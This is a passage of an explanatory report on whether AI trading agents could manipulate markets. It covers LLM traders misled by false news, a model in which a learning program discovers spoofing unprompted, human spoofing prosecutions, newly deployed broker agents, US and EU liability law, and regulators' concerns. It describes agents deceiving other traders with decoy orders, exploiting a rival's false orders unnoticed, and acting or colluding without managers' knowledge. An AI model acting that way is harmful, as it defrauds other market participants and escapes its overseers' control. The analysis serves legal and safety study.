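People's prices moved steadily towards $2.00 over the five rounds, but among the models only the smallest showed a similar trend. GPT-5.4 often improved its offers by a cent at a time without reaching a deal. The human figures come from a single session and the model figures are averages over ten, but the gap between them is large.

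To show that a deceiver made prices inaccurate, an experiment therefore needs a comparison market without one. The result doesn't mean that these models are easy to mislead, because a trader who haggles over every cent, and so is slow to reach the right price, may also be slow to move toward a false one.

### Reconciling the results

The herding and false-news results can both be right, because they concern different kinds of evidence, other traders' orders and written reports. Traders who ignore each other's orders can still all sell at once if they read the same report. On this view, language models are easier to mislead with words than with trades.

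In Wang and Saxena's tests, DeepSeek sold in 89 per cent of cases when the price had just fallen by 6 per cent and its holding was losing money, even without any news, while Luna never sold on price changes alone. So whether false trades can mislead an AI trader probably depends on the model.

The traders may instead have accepted false news because they had nothing to check it against, whereas Hansen and Lee's traders each had a private clue. GPT-4o's results fit this explanation, because it rejected false technical figures that contradicted its own data but accepted 93 per cent of false reports about events it couldn't check. GPT-5's results fit less well, because the false figures changed 60 per cent of its decisions. Ross's traders also had their own estimates, but abandoned these estimates when the commentary criticised them.

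One experiment could separate these explanations. The experimenters would give each trader a private clue, then add a false report, a true report or a series of misleading purchases. They would run each version with people and with several models, both with and without an instruction to maximise profit. If the models resisted the purchases but believed the false report despite their clues, the source of the evidence would explain the difference. If the clues protected them from both, well-informed AI traders would be harder to mislead than the false-news experiments suggest. If the instruction to maximise profit made them follow the purchases, the herding experiments would be weak evidence that agents trading for profit are hard to mislead.

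## Evidence from order data, past cases and deployed agents

The experiments so far took place in simulated markets. In *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas used Nasdaq order data from April 2023 to test whether a learning program would have a reason to spoof a real exchange. They found that it would, provided traders respond to a false imbalance in the order book as they do to a real one.

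### How traders respond to an unbalanced book

Imbalance here is Gould and Bonart's measure, which compares the number of shares wanted at the best bid with the number offered at the best ask. Cartea and colleagues call a book sell-heavy if the imbalance is below −1/3, meaning sellers offer more than twice as many shares as buyers want. They call it buy-heavy above 1/3 and neutral in between.

The table shows how this affected trading in Apple shares. An immediate sell order accepts the best bid instead of waiting for a buyer.

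| Apple's order book | Immediate sell orders per second | Average size | Shares sold per second | Chance that a new bid fills within 5 seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buy-heavy | 0.058 | 135 | 7.8 | 47% |
| Neutral | 0.179 | 103 | 18.5 | 52% |
| Sell-heavy | 0.606 | 64 | 39.0 | 62% |

Sell orders arrived more than three times as often in a sell-heavy book as in a neutral one, but they were smaller, so the number of shares reaching the waiting bids roughly doubled. The chance that a new bid would fill rose by less, from 52 to 62 per cent over five seconds and from 15 to 22 per cent over one second.

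A trader who wants to buy at the bid could display a large false sell order and buy from some of the people who then hurry to sell. The spoofer pays the bid instead of the higher ask, so this kind of spoofing can be profitable even if the price never moves.

A survey of trading firms by the Dutch financial regulator, cited by Cartea and colleagues, found that the firms' algorithms use between 100 and 1,000 inputs and that imbalance is one of the key ones.

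### How ordinary actions combine into spoofing

The program in the model is a market maker with seven possible actions. It can place a small or a large waiting order on either side of the book, buy or sell one unit immediately, or do nothing. It places waiting orders at the best price, and they expire before its next decision. Cartea and colleagues count a sequence of two actions as spoofing, in which the program places a large order on one side and then, at the next step, a waiting order on the other.

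The program's reward at each step is

change in wealth − α × (units held)².

The program earns half the spread when a waiting order fills, because it buys below the mid price or sells above it, and pays half the spread when it trades immediately. The parameter α is the program's inventory aversion, meaning how heavily its owner penalises it for the risk of holding or owing shares.

Suppose the program holds two units of Cisco, whose spread is about one cent, and the book is sell-heavy. The table below compares three plans for the next ten seconds. The chances come from the Nasdaq data, and the calculation assumes the book stays sell-heavy unless the program changes it.

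| Plan | Chance the first order fills | Chance the second order fills | Average profit before the penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sell, then sell again | 6.7% | 6.7% | 0.07 cents |
| Small buy, then sell | 18.5% | 6.7% | 0.13 cents |
| Large buy, then sell | 18.5% | 17.7% | 0.18 cents |

Placing the large buy order and then selling is spoofing. It works better than starting with a small buy order because the large one makes the order book buy-heavy, which more than doubles the chance of a sale. A learning algorithm can learn this strategy without any concept of spoofing. Like the Q-learning formula, it credits each action with the value of the situation that follows, so the large buy order gets credit for making the later sale more likely.

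Counting only these ten seconds, spoofing is also better than selling twice if α is below about 0.06 cents. A higher α favors selling because selling reduces the program's holdings, while the large buy order might increase them from two units to three, which would raise the penalty from 4α to 9α per step.

Cartea and colleagues proved that a program with shares to sell or buy back never spoofs if α is above a threshold proportional to the spread. If the spread were zero, the program could sell or buy back its shares immediately at no cost and would have no reason to spoof. This fits Gu and colleagues' finding that spoofing was less profitable in liquid markets. The proof also implies that an owner who chooses α only to control risk may be unknowingly deciding whether the program will spoof.

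The program sometimes earns more if its large order fills. It then buys in a sell-heavy book, sells in the buy-heavy book it has just created, and keeps the whole spread. In one situation that Cartea and colleagues examined in detail, spoofing Amazon shares was worthwhile only when the program would gain from such a fill, while spoofing Cisco shares could be worthwhile whether or not it would gain. A later presentation, *Spoofing and Manipulating Order Books with Learning Algorithms* (Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, 2024), uses "spoofing" only for cases where the program does better if the order doesn't fill. The large order misleads other traders in both cases, but a rule against orders that a trader intends to cancel might cover only one of them.

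### The Nasdaq test

Cartea and colleagues proved that spoofing is the best strategy for some values of α if a waiting sell order is more likely to fill than a waiting buy order in a buy-heavy book, and less likely in a sell-heavy book. To measure how likely orders were to fill, they added imaginary orders to the end of each queue in the Nasdaq records and checked whether later trades would have reached them.

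Apple, Amazon, Cisco, Intel, Microsoft and Tesla all met both conditions, whether the program made a decision every five seconds, every second or every half second. For each stock, any algorithm that finds the best strategy in this model will therefore spoof when α is within a certain range.

This test is fairly easy to pass because it mostly requires that orders fill more slowly on the crowded side of the book. No program traded on Nasdaq, and the data don't show how many real market makers use values of α in the relevant range.

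The result also depends on the assumption that a faked imbalance has the same effect as a real one. In the model, a large buy order always makes the book buy-heavy at the next step, even though the order has lapsed by then. Cartea and colleagues argue that this is realistic because other traders add orders on the same side and take time to react. But the Nasdaq data can't show how traders respond to a faked imbalance. Bad news about Apple, for example, could both fill the book with sell orders and make people want to sell immediately. A false order that filled the book in the same way might not prompt the same selling, because there would be no bad news.

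Cartea and colleagues relaxed part of this assumption by letting the false order sometimes fail to change the book. For most of the stocks, their conditions still held if the order worked 50 to 80 per cent of the time, depending on the stock. Cisco and Intel required 80 to 96 per cent. When the false order did work, however, the resulting imbalance still had the same effect in the model as a real one.

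A false imbalance would probably be less useful than a natural one. A book with 300 shares wanted and 900 offered has an imbalance of −0.5, and a new bid waits behind 300 shares. If a book has 600 shares on each side and a spoofer adds 1,200 to the sell side, the imbalance is also −0.5, but a new bid waits behind 600 shares, so twice as many have to be sold before it fills. The chances that Cartea and colleagues measured in naturally unbalanced books are therefore probably too high for a spoofer.

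The model also understates the risk of placing a large order, since at most one unit of it can fill. On a real exchange, a spoofer who offers 1,200 shares could end up selling all of them. Prices in the model move at random, whereas Gould and Bonart found that prices tend to fall when the book is sell-heavy. A program that buys at those times will often buy just before the price drops, so some of the profit in the Cisco example would disappear.

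The test shows that real order books contain the pattern that spoofing exploits, but it is weaker evidence that a program would make money by exploiting it.

### Two programs that learn together

Cartea and colleagues also simulated two market makers that trade the same stock. One was cautious, with an α ten times that of its more tolerant rival. Each program had data on the imbalance and its own holdings but not on its rival's holdings. The programs first trained separately, then kept learning while trading together.

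In one version, based on Amazon data with a decision every half second, both programs started with four units. When the cautious program traded alone, it spoofed about 14.5 times in 50 steps. After learning alongside its rival, it spoofed only 1.2 times, while the tolerant program spoofed 15.2 times. According to Cartea and colleagues, the cautious program learned to let its rival unbalance the book and then took advantage of the result. This also kept two false orders on opposite sides from cancelling each other out. An investigator who looked only at the cautious program's orders would find little wrong with them.

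Cartea and colleagues also conclude that learning together increases spoofing when both programs start with no shares. This is doubtful, because their figures for programs trading alone appear to be in the wrong columns. When a program starts with four units and trades alone, the other program's starting holding should not affect how often it spoofs. Yet for Amazon, with a decision every second, the cautious program's average is 14.78 in one column and 18.52 in another. If the figures are rearranged so that they agree, learning together made the cautious program spoof less and hardly affected the tolerant one.

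### What spoofing by people has done to markets

Studies of human spoofers provide better evidence that false orders work. In a typical case, the spoofer displays far more than he trades. CRA's *Layered Orders* (2022), a consultancy's review of such cases, describes US prosecutors' allegations that Christian Trunz, a JPMorgan trader, placed eight orders to buy a total of 40 lots of platinum futures and immediately afterwards sold four lots through a genuine order.

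Researchers usually need data that link each order to an account, and exchanges rarely publish such data. Lee, Eom and Park (2013), in *Microstructure-based manipulation*, had them for the Korea Exchange. They looked for orders that had little chance of filling but made the order book seem unbalanced, and found that the traders who placed them earned substantial extra profits. These traders tended to choose volatile, low-priced shares in smaller companies with less transparent management. About half of the false orders accompanied day trading.

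When the exchange later changed what order information it disclosed, the number of these orders fell drastically. This suggests that the traders had placed them mainly for others to see, since someone who really wanted to buy at a distant price would have had less reason to stop.

Yun-Yi Wang's 2019 study of index futures in Taiwan also found that spoofing was profitable. According to *Does High Frequency Market Manipulation Harm Market Quality?* (Brogaard, Li and Yang, 2023), the study linked spoofing to higher trading volume, wider spreads and more volatile prices. The profits in both countries are evidence that false imbalances can mislead real traders. But people choose when to spoof, so they may get better results than a program that spoofs every few seconds. The correlations are also hard to interpret, since spoofers may prefer volatile markets.

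Brogaard and colleagues tried to separate cause from effect using records of 127 Canadian stocks from May 2010 to July 2011, in which every trader had an anonymous identifier. Drawing on court cases such as the prosecution of the futures trader Michael Coscia, they looked for cases where a trader placed a genuine order and, within a second, a larger order on the other side at a price better than the best available. The trader also had to cancel the larger order within a second of the genuine one filling or being withdrawn.

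They found 128 such attempts per stock on an average day, and the genuine order filled in about five of them. These figures are rough. The method may count some innocent cancellations because it can't establish what a trader intended. It also misses slower spoofing and any false order placed behind the best price, such as the one in Wang's example.

Brogaard and colleagues estimated the effect of spoofing using 12 announcements by the US Securities and Exchange Commission about manipulation cases. In the five days after an announcement, spoofing fell in Canadian stocks that were also listed in the United States, compared with stocks listed only in Canada. The researchers then checked whether trading conditions improved in the same stocks. The table shows the estimated effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in successful spoofing (a standard deviation measures how much it normally varies),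 next to the result of a simple comparison that ignores the announcements.

| Measure | Estimate using the announcements | Simple comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effective spread (based on the prices customers actually got) | +65% | +28% |
| Pricing error (how far prices stray from an estimated efficient price) | +26% | +9% |
| Volatility from minute to minute | +12% | +3% |

Williams and Skrzypacz's model predicts the direction of all three effects, and the rise in pricing error is evidence against applying Hanson and Oprea's optimism about manipulators to spoofing. The size of the effects is less certain because the announcements concerned manipulation in general, and one was about a scheme to inflate the prices of tiny companies. If they also discouraged other misconduct, the method would wrongly attribute the resulting benefits to the decline in spoofing.

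Do and Putniņš (2023) worked instead from prosecuted cases, which other researchers have also used to train programs that detect manipulation. Such cases are more likely to be real spoofing than orders selected by a filter, but they include only people who got caught. Some of these people traded in very large markets. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices briefly collapsed. According to Financier Worldwide's *Spoofing the order book*, the US futures regulator alleged that spoofing by a trader named Sarao contributed to an extreme imbalance in a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index, which is a narrower claim than that he caused the crash.

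### An experiment on 817 prediction markets

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, traded in 817 prediction markets to push their prices in random directions, then recorded the prices every hour. The effects faded somewhat but were still visible 60 days later. Markets were harder to manipulate if they had more traders, more trading or an outside source of probability estimates.

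Because the researchers chose at random whether to push each price up or down, news about the events is unlikely to explain the result. The experiment confirms, outside the laboratory, that trades based on no information can move a price for a long time. An outside estimate probably helps because it lets traders recognise a wrong price without guessing why it moved.

The experiment doesn't show that an agent could profit this way, since buying and reselling normally loses money unless others follow. A lasting distortion would be more useful to someone with another stake in the price. An agent trying to profit from a distortion would do best in markets with few traders, where its trades move the price most.

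### Where AI agents trade now

US brokers began letting customers' AI agents trade in 2026. According to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026), the broker Public started introducing agents on 31 March, and its larger competitor Robinhood opened share trading to them on 27 May. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase launched a similar service on 11 June, and the financial company SoFi followed later that month. Robinhood treats the agents as third-party tools and states that it doesn't control, supervise or audit them. It can presumably see the orders an agent sends, but not necessarily the instructions behind them.

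Most of these customers probably trade too little to move a large company's share price by themselves. The risk is greater when few people trade a share, or when many agents use the same model and react to the same false report, as in Wang and Saxena's simulation.

Cryptocurrency projects started earlier, but many of their "agents" do not actively trade. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026) examined ten prominent investment projects that advertised their use of AI. Only three actively traded with pooled money. Two followed passive strategies, such as depositing funds to earn interest, and the other five gave advice or simulated trades. The sums were also small. In November 2025, the trading agent Eliza managed about $139,000, and Alpha Arena, a public contest between language models, had about $42,000.

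Small sums can still move prices in small markets, so a thinly traded token is easier to manipulate than Apple shares. Eliza's developers told Yu and colleagues that they had targeted little-known tokens, where an agent could profit from information before the price reflected it. But the developers were not very impressed with their agents and said that "LLMs cannot trade well" without human insight.

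Yu and colleagues examined 11 funds run by agents and the tokens that the funds' promoters had sold to the public. The funds had over $30 million in unrealised gains, while token holders had lost a combined $191.7 million. The tokens had fallen by an average of 93 per cent from their highest prices. Yu and colleagues compare this pattern to a pump and dump but attribute the high prices to excitement about AI, not to a coordinated scheme. The losses aren't evidence that the agents misled anyone, because buyers may have had false beliefs about the agents that the agents didn't cause.

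Large investment firms seem more cautious about agents. In November 2026, *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reported that traders expected to keep their jobs for a while, partly because an agent might go rogue. But the article concerns agents that would take over a human trader's work. Specialised trading firms already use machine learning in their algorithms, a practice covered by the Dutch regulator's survey. Those algorithms are much more like Cartea's market maker than a chatbot with a brokerage account is, and they trade much faster than the chatbot.

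### Why public data could not reveal an agent that manipulates by itself

None of the cases or field studies above identifies an AI agent that manipulated a price without a person planning it. Cointelegraph's *South Korea says API crypto trading now makes up 30% of market* reports that the country's financial regulator described manipulation with automated tools, including repeated small trades, spoofed orders and coordinated activity across several accounts. The regulator blamed traders who were using the tools to manipulate prices, so these cases don't show that a program discovered the tactics.

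The lack of a known example is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because public data would probably not reveal one. Public records of an order book usually leave out who placed each order. An outsider might see a large bid disappear just after a sale, but couldn't tell whether the same trader placed both orders. Lee and Brogaard could match orders to traders only because they had private data.

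Even identifying the account would not show who made the decision to trade. Cryptocurrency transactions are unusually easy to follow because anyone can look up what an address has bought and sold. Yet Yu and colleagues could not verify that any of the four projects with public addresses traded without human help. The public records don't show whether a program started a transaction or a person approved it.

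An investigator who established that a program had chosen the orders would still have to find out why. A program that spoofs because its owner described the tactic produces the same orders as one that learned it while maximising profit. To tell them apart, the investigator would need the owner's instructions, the training reward and records of how the program's behaviour developed. Firms keep these private, and a firm that found its own program spoofing would have a reason not to publish them.

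An agent's manipulation might also look different from a person's. Brogaard's method searches for order sequences that resemble those in past court cases, which involved people. Cartea and colleagues point out that a false order can be in one market and the genuine order in another, and that several programs can benefit from each other's false orders. A program could also let a false order expire instead of cancelling it, or profit when the order fills. A search based on human habits could miss all of these.

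Someone with access to the program could retrain a copy in a simulated market that hides the order book from other traders, then check whether the false orders disappear. The training records would show whether anyone had told the program to place them.

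## Legal liability when no person intended to mislead

In the United States, manipulation usually requires a person who meant to mislead others or was reckless about it, so evidence that a program learned to manipulate by itself could help its owner in court. In the European Union and the United Kingdom, the effect of the trades is often enough to establish manipulation, so the same agent could put its owner in breach of the rules there but not in the United States.

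### The legal tests

In the US, the Commodity Exchange Act covers futures and many other derivatives, and the Securities Exchange Act covers shares. The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation (*Regulation (EU) No 596/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2014) covers both shares and derivatives. The table shows the main rules.

| Rule | What it bans | Required state of mind |
| --- | --- | --- |
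| US spoofing ban (Commodity Exchange Act) | Orders the trader means to cancel before they fill | Intent to cancel when placing the order |
| US closing-period rule (same act) | Disregard for orderly trading in the closing period | Intent or recklessness |
| US Rule 180.1 (same act) | Manipulative or fraudulent schemes connected with derivatives | Intent or recklessness, and wilfulness for a crime |
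| Section 9(a)(2), Securities Exchange Act | A series of trades that moves a price or creates apparent activity | The purpose of inducing others to trade |
| Section 10(b), Securities Exchange Act | Manipulative or deceptive devices | Intent to deceive, though most courts accept recklessness |
| EU Article 12(1)(a) | Trades, orders or other behaviour that gives misleading signals or secures an artificial price | None stated |
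| EU Article 12(1)(c) | Spreading misleading information | The person knew, or ought to have known |
| EU Article 12(1)(d), false inputs | Giving false information to a benchmark | The person knew, or ought to have known |
| EU Article 12(1)(d), other behaviour | Anything else that manipulates a benchmark's calculation | None stated |

Recklessness means, roughly, ignoring an obvious danger. According to guidance from the CFTC, the US futures regulator, Congress did not extend the spoofing ban to recklessness, although it used the words "intentional or reckless disregard" in the closing-period rule next to the ban. A firm that carelessly lets its program spoof has therefore not broken the ban.

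Section 9(a)(2) fits a trader who buys shares so that momentum traders will follow. It fits less well when a trader buys shares to raise a benchmark, because he gains from the higher price whether or not anyone follows.

### Proving intent from a program's design

In the best-known spoofing prosecution, the trading programs did what their owner had asked for. In 2011 the futures trader Michael Coscia used two programs that made him $1.4 million in about ten weeks. The Seventh Circuit federal appeals court's ruling, *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017), describes one round of trading in copper futures. Coscia offered five contracts slightly above the market price, then placed large buy orders at rising prices until someone bought his five. He then did the reverse, displaying offers to sell 184 contracts while he bought five back at a lower price. The sequence took about two-thirds of a second.

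Coscia argued that his large orders were real because anyone quick enough could have accepted them. The court replied that he had confused "illusory orders with an illusion of market movement". Placing the orders was a crime because of what he intended to do with them at the time.

Prosecutors proved this largely from the software. Its designer, Jeremiah Park, testified that Coscia wanted it to act "like a decoy". The program cancelled the large orders as soon as one of them began to fill, once the small order had filled completely, or after a set time, usually measured in milliseconds. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, 35.61 per cent of his small orders filled, compared with 0.08 per cent of his large ones. Only 0.57 per cent of his large orders stayed in the market for more than a second, while 65 per cent of other high-frequency traders' large orders did. The jury convicted him, and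 he received a three-year prison sentence.

Coscia said he got the idea from noticing on his screen that more trading happened when one side of the market was larger than the other. Cartea and colleagues found the same pattern in the Nasdaq data, and their program could learn to exploit it from its rewards alone. If it did, nobody would have asked for a decoy, and no programmer could explain the cancellation rules to a jury. Prosecutors would still have the fill rates. The court accepted this kind of circumstantial evidence to show what Coscia intended, but fill rates are much weaker evidence of intent when the person never chose the strategy.

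A learned strategy may also fall outside the definition of spoofing. Coscia cited a figure that high-frequency traders cancel 98 per cent of their orders. The court distinguished him from lawful traders, who cancel because of something that happens after they place an order, whereas Coscia always meant to cancel. Cartea's program sometimes earns more when its large order fills, and otherwise lets the order expire. Even if a court attributed the program's plan to its owner, it would be hard to call that plan an intent to cancel.

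Prosecutors can also charge spoofers with fraud. Quinn Emanuel's *Seventh Circuit Holds Spoofing Is Fraud*, a law firm's summary, reports that in August 2025 the Seventh Circuit upheld this approach against three former JPMorgan traders, rejecting their argument that their false orders did not misrepresent an essential part of any bargain. The ruling makes it easier to prosecute people who spoof, but it does little about programs that learn to spoof unprompted, because fraud also requires an intent to defraud.

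### Real trades with a dishonest purpose

The closest human parallel to an agent that moves a benchmark is the case of Neil Phillips, a hedge fund manager, as described in the Second Circuit's ruling in *United States v. Phillips* (2025). His fund had paid about $2 million for an option that would pay $20 million if the dollar fell below 12.50 South African rand at any moment before the option expired. In the early hours of 26 December 2017, with American and European markets closed, Phillips told a banker in Singapore to sell dollars until the rate fell below 12.50. The banker sold $725 million in less than an hour, and Phillips told the banker to stop when the rate touched 12.499.

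The rate soon recovered to 12.545. If the fund had bought all the dollars back at that price, it would have lost less than $3 million, ignoring the price impact of the purchases, compared with the $20 million payout. Like the trader who overpays for shares to collect on cash-settled contracts, the fund could accept a small loss on its trades to collect a larger payout.

All of these trades were real, and the court noted that in such cases intent can be the only difference between lawful trading and manipulation. The trial judge told the jury that Phillips had to have made the trades for the purpose of affecting the exchange rate and defrauding the other party to the option, and that knowing they would affect the rate was not enough. If he also had a legitimate purpose, the jury had to ask whether he would have made the same trades, at the same times and in the same amounts, without the intent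 to deceive.

Phillips argued on appeal that prosecutors had to prove both that deception was his only purpose and that he had created an artificial price. The appeals court rejected both arguments in September 2025. The Supreme Court declined in June 2026 to hear the case (Lambert, 2026, *US Supreme Court Denies Latest Phillips Appeal*).

The evidence against Phillips included chat messages in which he told the banker that his "aim" was to "trade thru" 12.50. A reinforcement-learning agent would leave no such messages, but a language-model agent might, since these models often write out a plan before acting. A court would then have to decide whether a plan that no person read before the trade is evidence of anyone's intent, a question *Phillips* does not answer.

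An owner might instead argue that the trading platform allowed everything the agent did. According to WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025), Avraham Eisenberg argued that his actions in a scheme involving the cryptocurrency platform Mango Markets were lawful because the platform's code permitted them. The court reversed his convictions, but it did not accept this argument for trades on other platforms that moved the price of the MNGO token, which it judged by their effect on the broader market. So an agent that profits from a gap in one platform's rules may still be trading unlawfully.

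All three recent cases concern people who planned the trades themselves. They clarify what counts as manipulation, but not who is responsible when a program develops a manipulative strategy on its own.

### Europe's focus on misleading signals

Under Article 12(1)(a) of the European Union regulation, as it stood in December 2024, a trade or order counts as manipulation if it gives, or is likely to give, a misleading signal about supply, demand or price, or if it secures a price at an "abnormal or artificial level". Nobody has to prove the trader's intent. Article 12 specifically mentions algorithmic and high-frequency strategies, and its examples of manipulation include orders that create a misleading signal or make genuine orders harder to identify. Cartea's program could therefore be manipulating the market whether its large order fills, expires or is cancelled.

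The main exception requires the trader to show that they had a legitimate reason and followed an "accepted market practice". A national regulator must have approved the practice in advance, after considering matters such as its transparency and effect on liquidity. The exception covers only Article 12(1)(a), so it is no defence to manipulating a benchmark under Article 12(1)(d). Separate exemptions cover companies buying back their own shares, banks supporting the price of a new share issue, and central banks carrying out monetary policy. None of them seems likely to cover trading by an agent that learned to manipulate.

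Liability under the rules on statements depends on the speaker's state of mind, but carelessness can be enough. A firm whose language model posts a false takeover rumour could be liable if it ought to have known the rumour was false. Even a true statement can be manipulation. Article 12(2)(d) covers people who own an asset, publicly give an opinion about it without properly disclosing their interest, and profit from the effect on its price. Van Bommel's investor, who buys shares, truthfully posts that they are undervalued and sells when the price overshoots, would probably break this rule.

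The United Kingdom kept the European Union regulation when it left the bloc and can amend its own version. Criminal cases in Europe are closer to American ones. *AI Trading and the Limits of the EU Enforcement Regime* notes that prosecutors usually have to prove a guilty state of mind. When a program manipulates the market without being told to, Europe's advantage is therefore mostly in fines and other regulatory penalties.

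### One agent and four people

Suppose a trading firm runs an agent bought from a developer. A customer gives the agent control of an account and tells it only to maximise profit. The account holds the 5,000 cash-settled contracts from the earlier example, which pay according to a share's closing price on a certain day. Like Shearer and colleagues' simulated manipulator, the agent learns to lose money on trades in order to gain on a benchmark. It buys 2,500 shares just before the close and sells them afterwards, losing $6,250 on the shares and gaining $12,500 on the contracts. It repeats this every month.

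The US spoofing ban does not cover these trades, because the agent's orders are meant to be filled. The anti-fraud rules could apply, as they did to Phillips, but only if somebody was at least reckless. In Europe, the purchases could count as manipulating a benchmark's calculation, or as trades at the market close that mislead investors who rely on the displayed price. A defendant might argue that the word "manipulates" in the benchmark rule implies a purpose. The rule on trades at the close leaves less room for this argument, because it covers trades that have, or are likely to have, a misleading effect.

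A developer who sold a general profit-maximiser, and had no reason to expect it to mislead other traders, faces little risk of liability under US law. If the developer's own tests had shown the agent losing money on purchases just before the close, selling it anyway could support a finding of recklessness. The position is less clear in Europe. Article 12 of the EU Market Abuse Regulation covers "any other behaviour" that misleads the market, as well as trades and orders, but selling software to a firm doesn't by itself send the market a signal.

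In the first month, the firm may have done nothing that US law treats as manipulation. Once someone there understands what the agent is doing, continuing to run it looks much more deliberate. But a criminal conviction under the instruction in *Phillips* would still require the purpose of moving the price, and a firm that tolerates the agent's profitable behavior could deny having that purpose. A civil case based on recklessness would be easier. In Europe, the firm could be liable from the first purchase, because the regulation applies to companies as well as people and the agent's trading had a misleading effect from the start.

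Suppose monitoring software flagged the purchases three months in a row and the supervisor closed each alert without looking into it. Missing one alert might be careless, but ignoring three starts to look reckless. Article 16 of the European regulation requires the firm to notify the regulator "without delay" once it has a reasonable suspicion of manipulation. The supervisor's personal liability for the trades depends on national law and on whether the supervisor took part in the decision to make them. Approving another month of trading might count as taking part, but leaving an alert unread probably wouldn't.

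Asking for profit is not evidence of wanting to deceive anyone, so the customer is fairly safe from liability in the United States unless he knew how the agent made the profit. But some US brokers now let customers connect an agent to their own brokerage accounts, and a customer who did so would be deploying the agent himself. Under a European-style rule, a retail customer could then commit benchmark manipulation without ever having heard of it.

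The case shows that the gap in American law covers the period before anyone at the firm could reasonably have noticed what the agent was doing, and that it can last much longer if nobody looks. A firm that relies on intent-based rules for protection therefore has a reason not to investigate how its most profitable agent makes money.

### Proposals to change the rules

Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl (2021), in *Machine Learning, Market Manipulation, and Collusion on Capital Markets*, argue that the law falls short when trading programs act autonomously and nobody can see why they chose a trade. A prosecutor then has trouble proving what anyone intended or what caused the trade. *AI Trading and the Limits of the EU Enforcement Regime* discusses the more radical option of abandoning tests based on state of mind and redefining manipulation.

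Yadav (2016), in *The Failure of Liability in Modern Markets*, sees automation as a problem for the whole existing liability framework, which she divides into liability for intent or recklessness, liability for negligence, and strict liability. Negligence means failing to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful.

Suppose an untested agent has a 10 per cent chance of learning a manipulation that costs other traders $2 million, and a $50,000 test would cut this to 2 per cent. The test reduces the expected harm from $200,000 to $40,000, so a firm that didn't run it would be negligent. Under a negligence rule, a firm that runs the test owes nothing if the agent manipulates anyway. It would therefore deploy an agent that earns $30,000 after all its costs, even though the expected cost to other traders is $40,000. Under strict liability,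 the firm would expect to pay that $40,000 itself, so it would not deploy the agent.

A negligence rule needs an agreed standard for reasonable testing, and there is no obvious standard for manipulation. Testing an agent on recorded prices would miss the problem because those prices don't react to what the agent does. Testing it in a simulated market would find manipulation only if the simulated traders were realistic enough to be misled. A firm could easily spend a lot on a test that its agent was bound to pass.

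Strict liability requires no proof of intent or negligence, but someone has to measure the harm. At Michael Coscia's spoofing trial, one trading firm put its loss at $480 in 400 milliseconds, another at $10,000 in an hour, and a third at perhaps a few hundred thousand dollars in all. Few firms would sue over $480, and many victims would never know they had lost anything. A regulator could collect a fine on their behalf, but it would still have to estimate the harm or set an arbitrary amount.

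### Whether existing duties are enough

Defenders of the present rules can reply that nearly every agent has someone who is supposed to be watching it. Trading firms must already test and supervise their algorithms. In Europe, exchanges must also look for manipulation, and both exchanges and firms must report suspicious orders. A regulator can punish a firm for failing in these duties without showing that anyone wanted to mislead the market. A firm that supervises its agent properly also learns what the agent is doing, so it can't plead ignorance for long.

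This argument seems right for most large firms in regulated markets. The four-person case would probably end with the first serious review of an alert. The argument is less convincing for customers who run their own agents, since the European reporting duty applies to people who arrange or execute trades professionally. It also depends on whether monitoring designed around human spoofers would recognise manipulation by a program. Otherwise, a firm could do everything expected of it and still profit from misleading people.

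Punishing poor supervision is also different from punishing manipulation. If the penalty for poor supervision is small and the agent earns a lot, a firm may make more money by supervising badly. Punishing poor supervision works only if the penalties are large enough to remove that incentive.

### The risk to honest traders

The main objection to judging trades by their effects is that honest trades move prices too. A fund that tracks a share index often needs to buy at the close, and its purchases can raise the closing price just as the agent's do. A trader who sincerely thinks a price is too high can push it down by selling short in large volumes. If moving a price were enough for liability, these traders would have to trade less or prove their innocence, and prices would reflect less of what they know.

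Europe's rule is narrower than that, because the signal has to be misleading or the price artificial. The index fund's purchase signals that someone wants the shares, which is true, so the signal isn't misleading. But some of the problem of intent remains. A bid for 200 shares is misleading only if the bidder doesn't want them, and the order book looks the same either way. To tell the difference, a regulator has to find out what the trader or the program would have done if the order had filled.

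The judge asked Phillips's jury whether he would have made the same trades without the intent to deceive. Nobody could test that on Phillips, but an investigator could test it on a trading agent by running a copy in a simulated market and changing what the agent stands to gain.

A fair test of whether the agent bought to raise the benchmark would leave its 5,000 contracts in place but calculate their payoff from what the closing price would have been without the agent's trades. An agent that was hedging would still have a reason to buy, but one that bought only to raise the benchmark would lose $6,250 a month and gain nothing, so with some retraining it should stop. Removing the contracts would not separate the two, because someone who holds contracts often trades the underlying asset to reduce risk and would also stop if the contracts disappeared. Phillips, for example, said in his defence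 that he bought rand to replace exposure he would lose when the option paid out.

A rule built on this test could hold firms liable for trades that make sense only because they distort a price, without proof of what any person intended. The index fund would not be liable, since it would buy at the close in either version. The test requires a simulator that reproduces how prices react, and the two sides in a lawsuit would presumably disagree about whose to use. It also requires the agent as it was on the day of the trades. An agent that keeps learning may have changed since then, and a developer may have withdrawn a language model that a customer rented.

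## Supervision, penalties and market design

Regulators could test agents before they trade, monitor them, punish their owners, or redesign the market so that misleading other traders is less profitable. So far, though, authorities have mostly discussed a different risk, that many agents might react to the same news in the same way.

### What authorities have said

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) distinguishes two risks. The first is that firms using similar models or data might take similar positions and then all sell together in a crisis. The second is that autonomous trading models might learn that crises are profitable and act to make them more likely, or might collude or manipulate prices without their managers knowing. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole financial system, presented these as possibilities and noted that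 such autonomous models did not yet appear to be in wide use.

An agent can profit from a crisis without deceiving anyone. It might sell shares because a lower price will force indebted funds to sell too. Those funds sell to repay their lenders, whatever they think the shares are worth. *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024) had already described such a trader, who sells an asset despite its low price because more selling is coming. Hall, an external member of the committee, worried that trading agents would make markets more correlated and that the agents' incentives would diverge from the public good.

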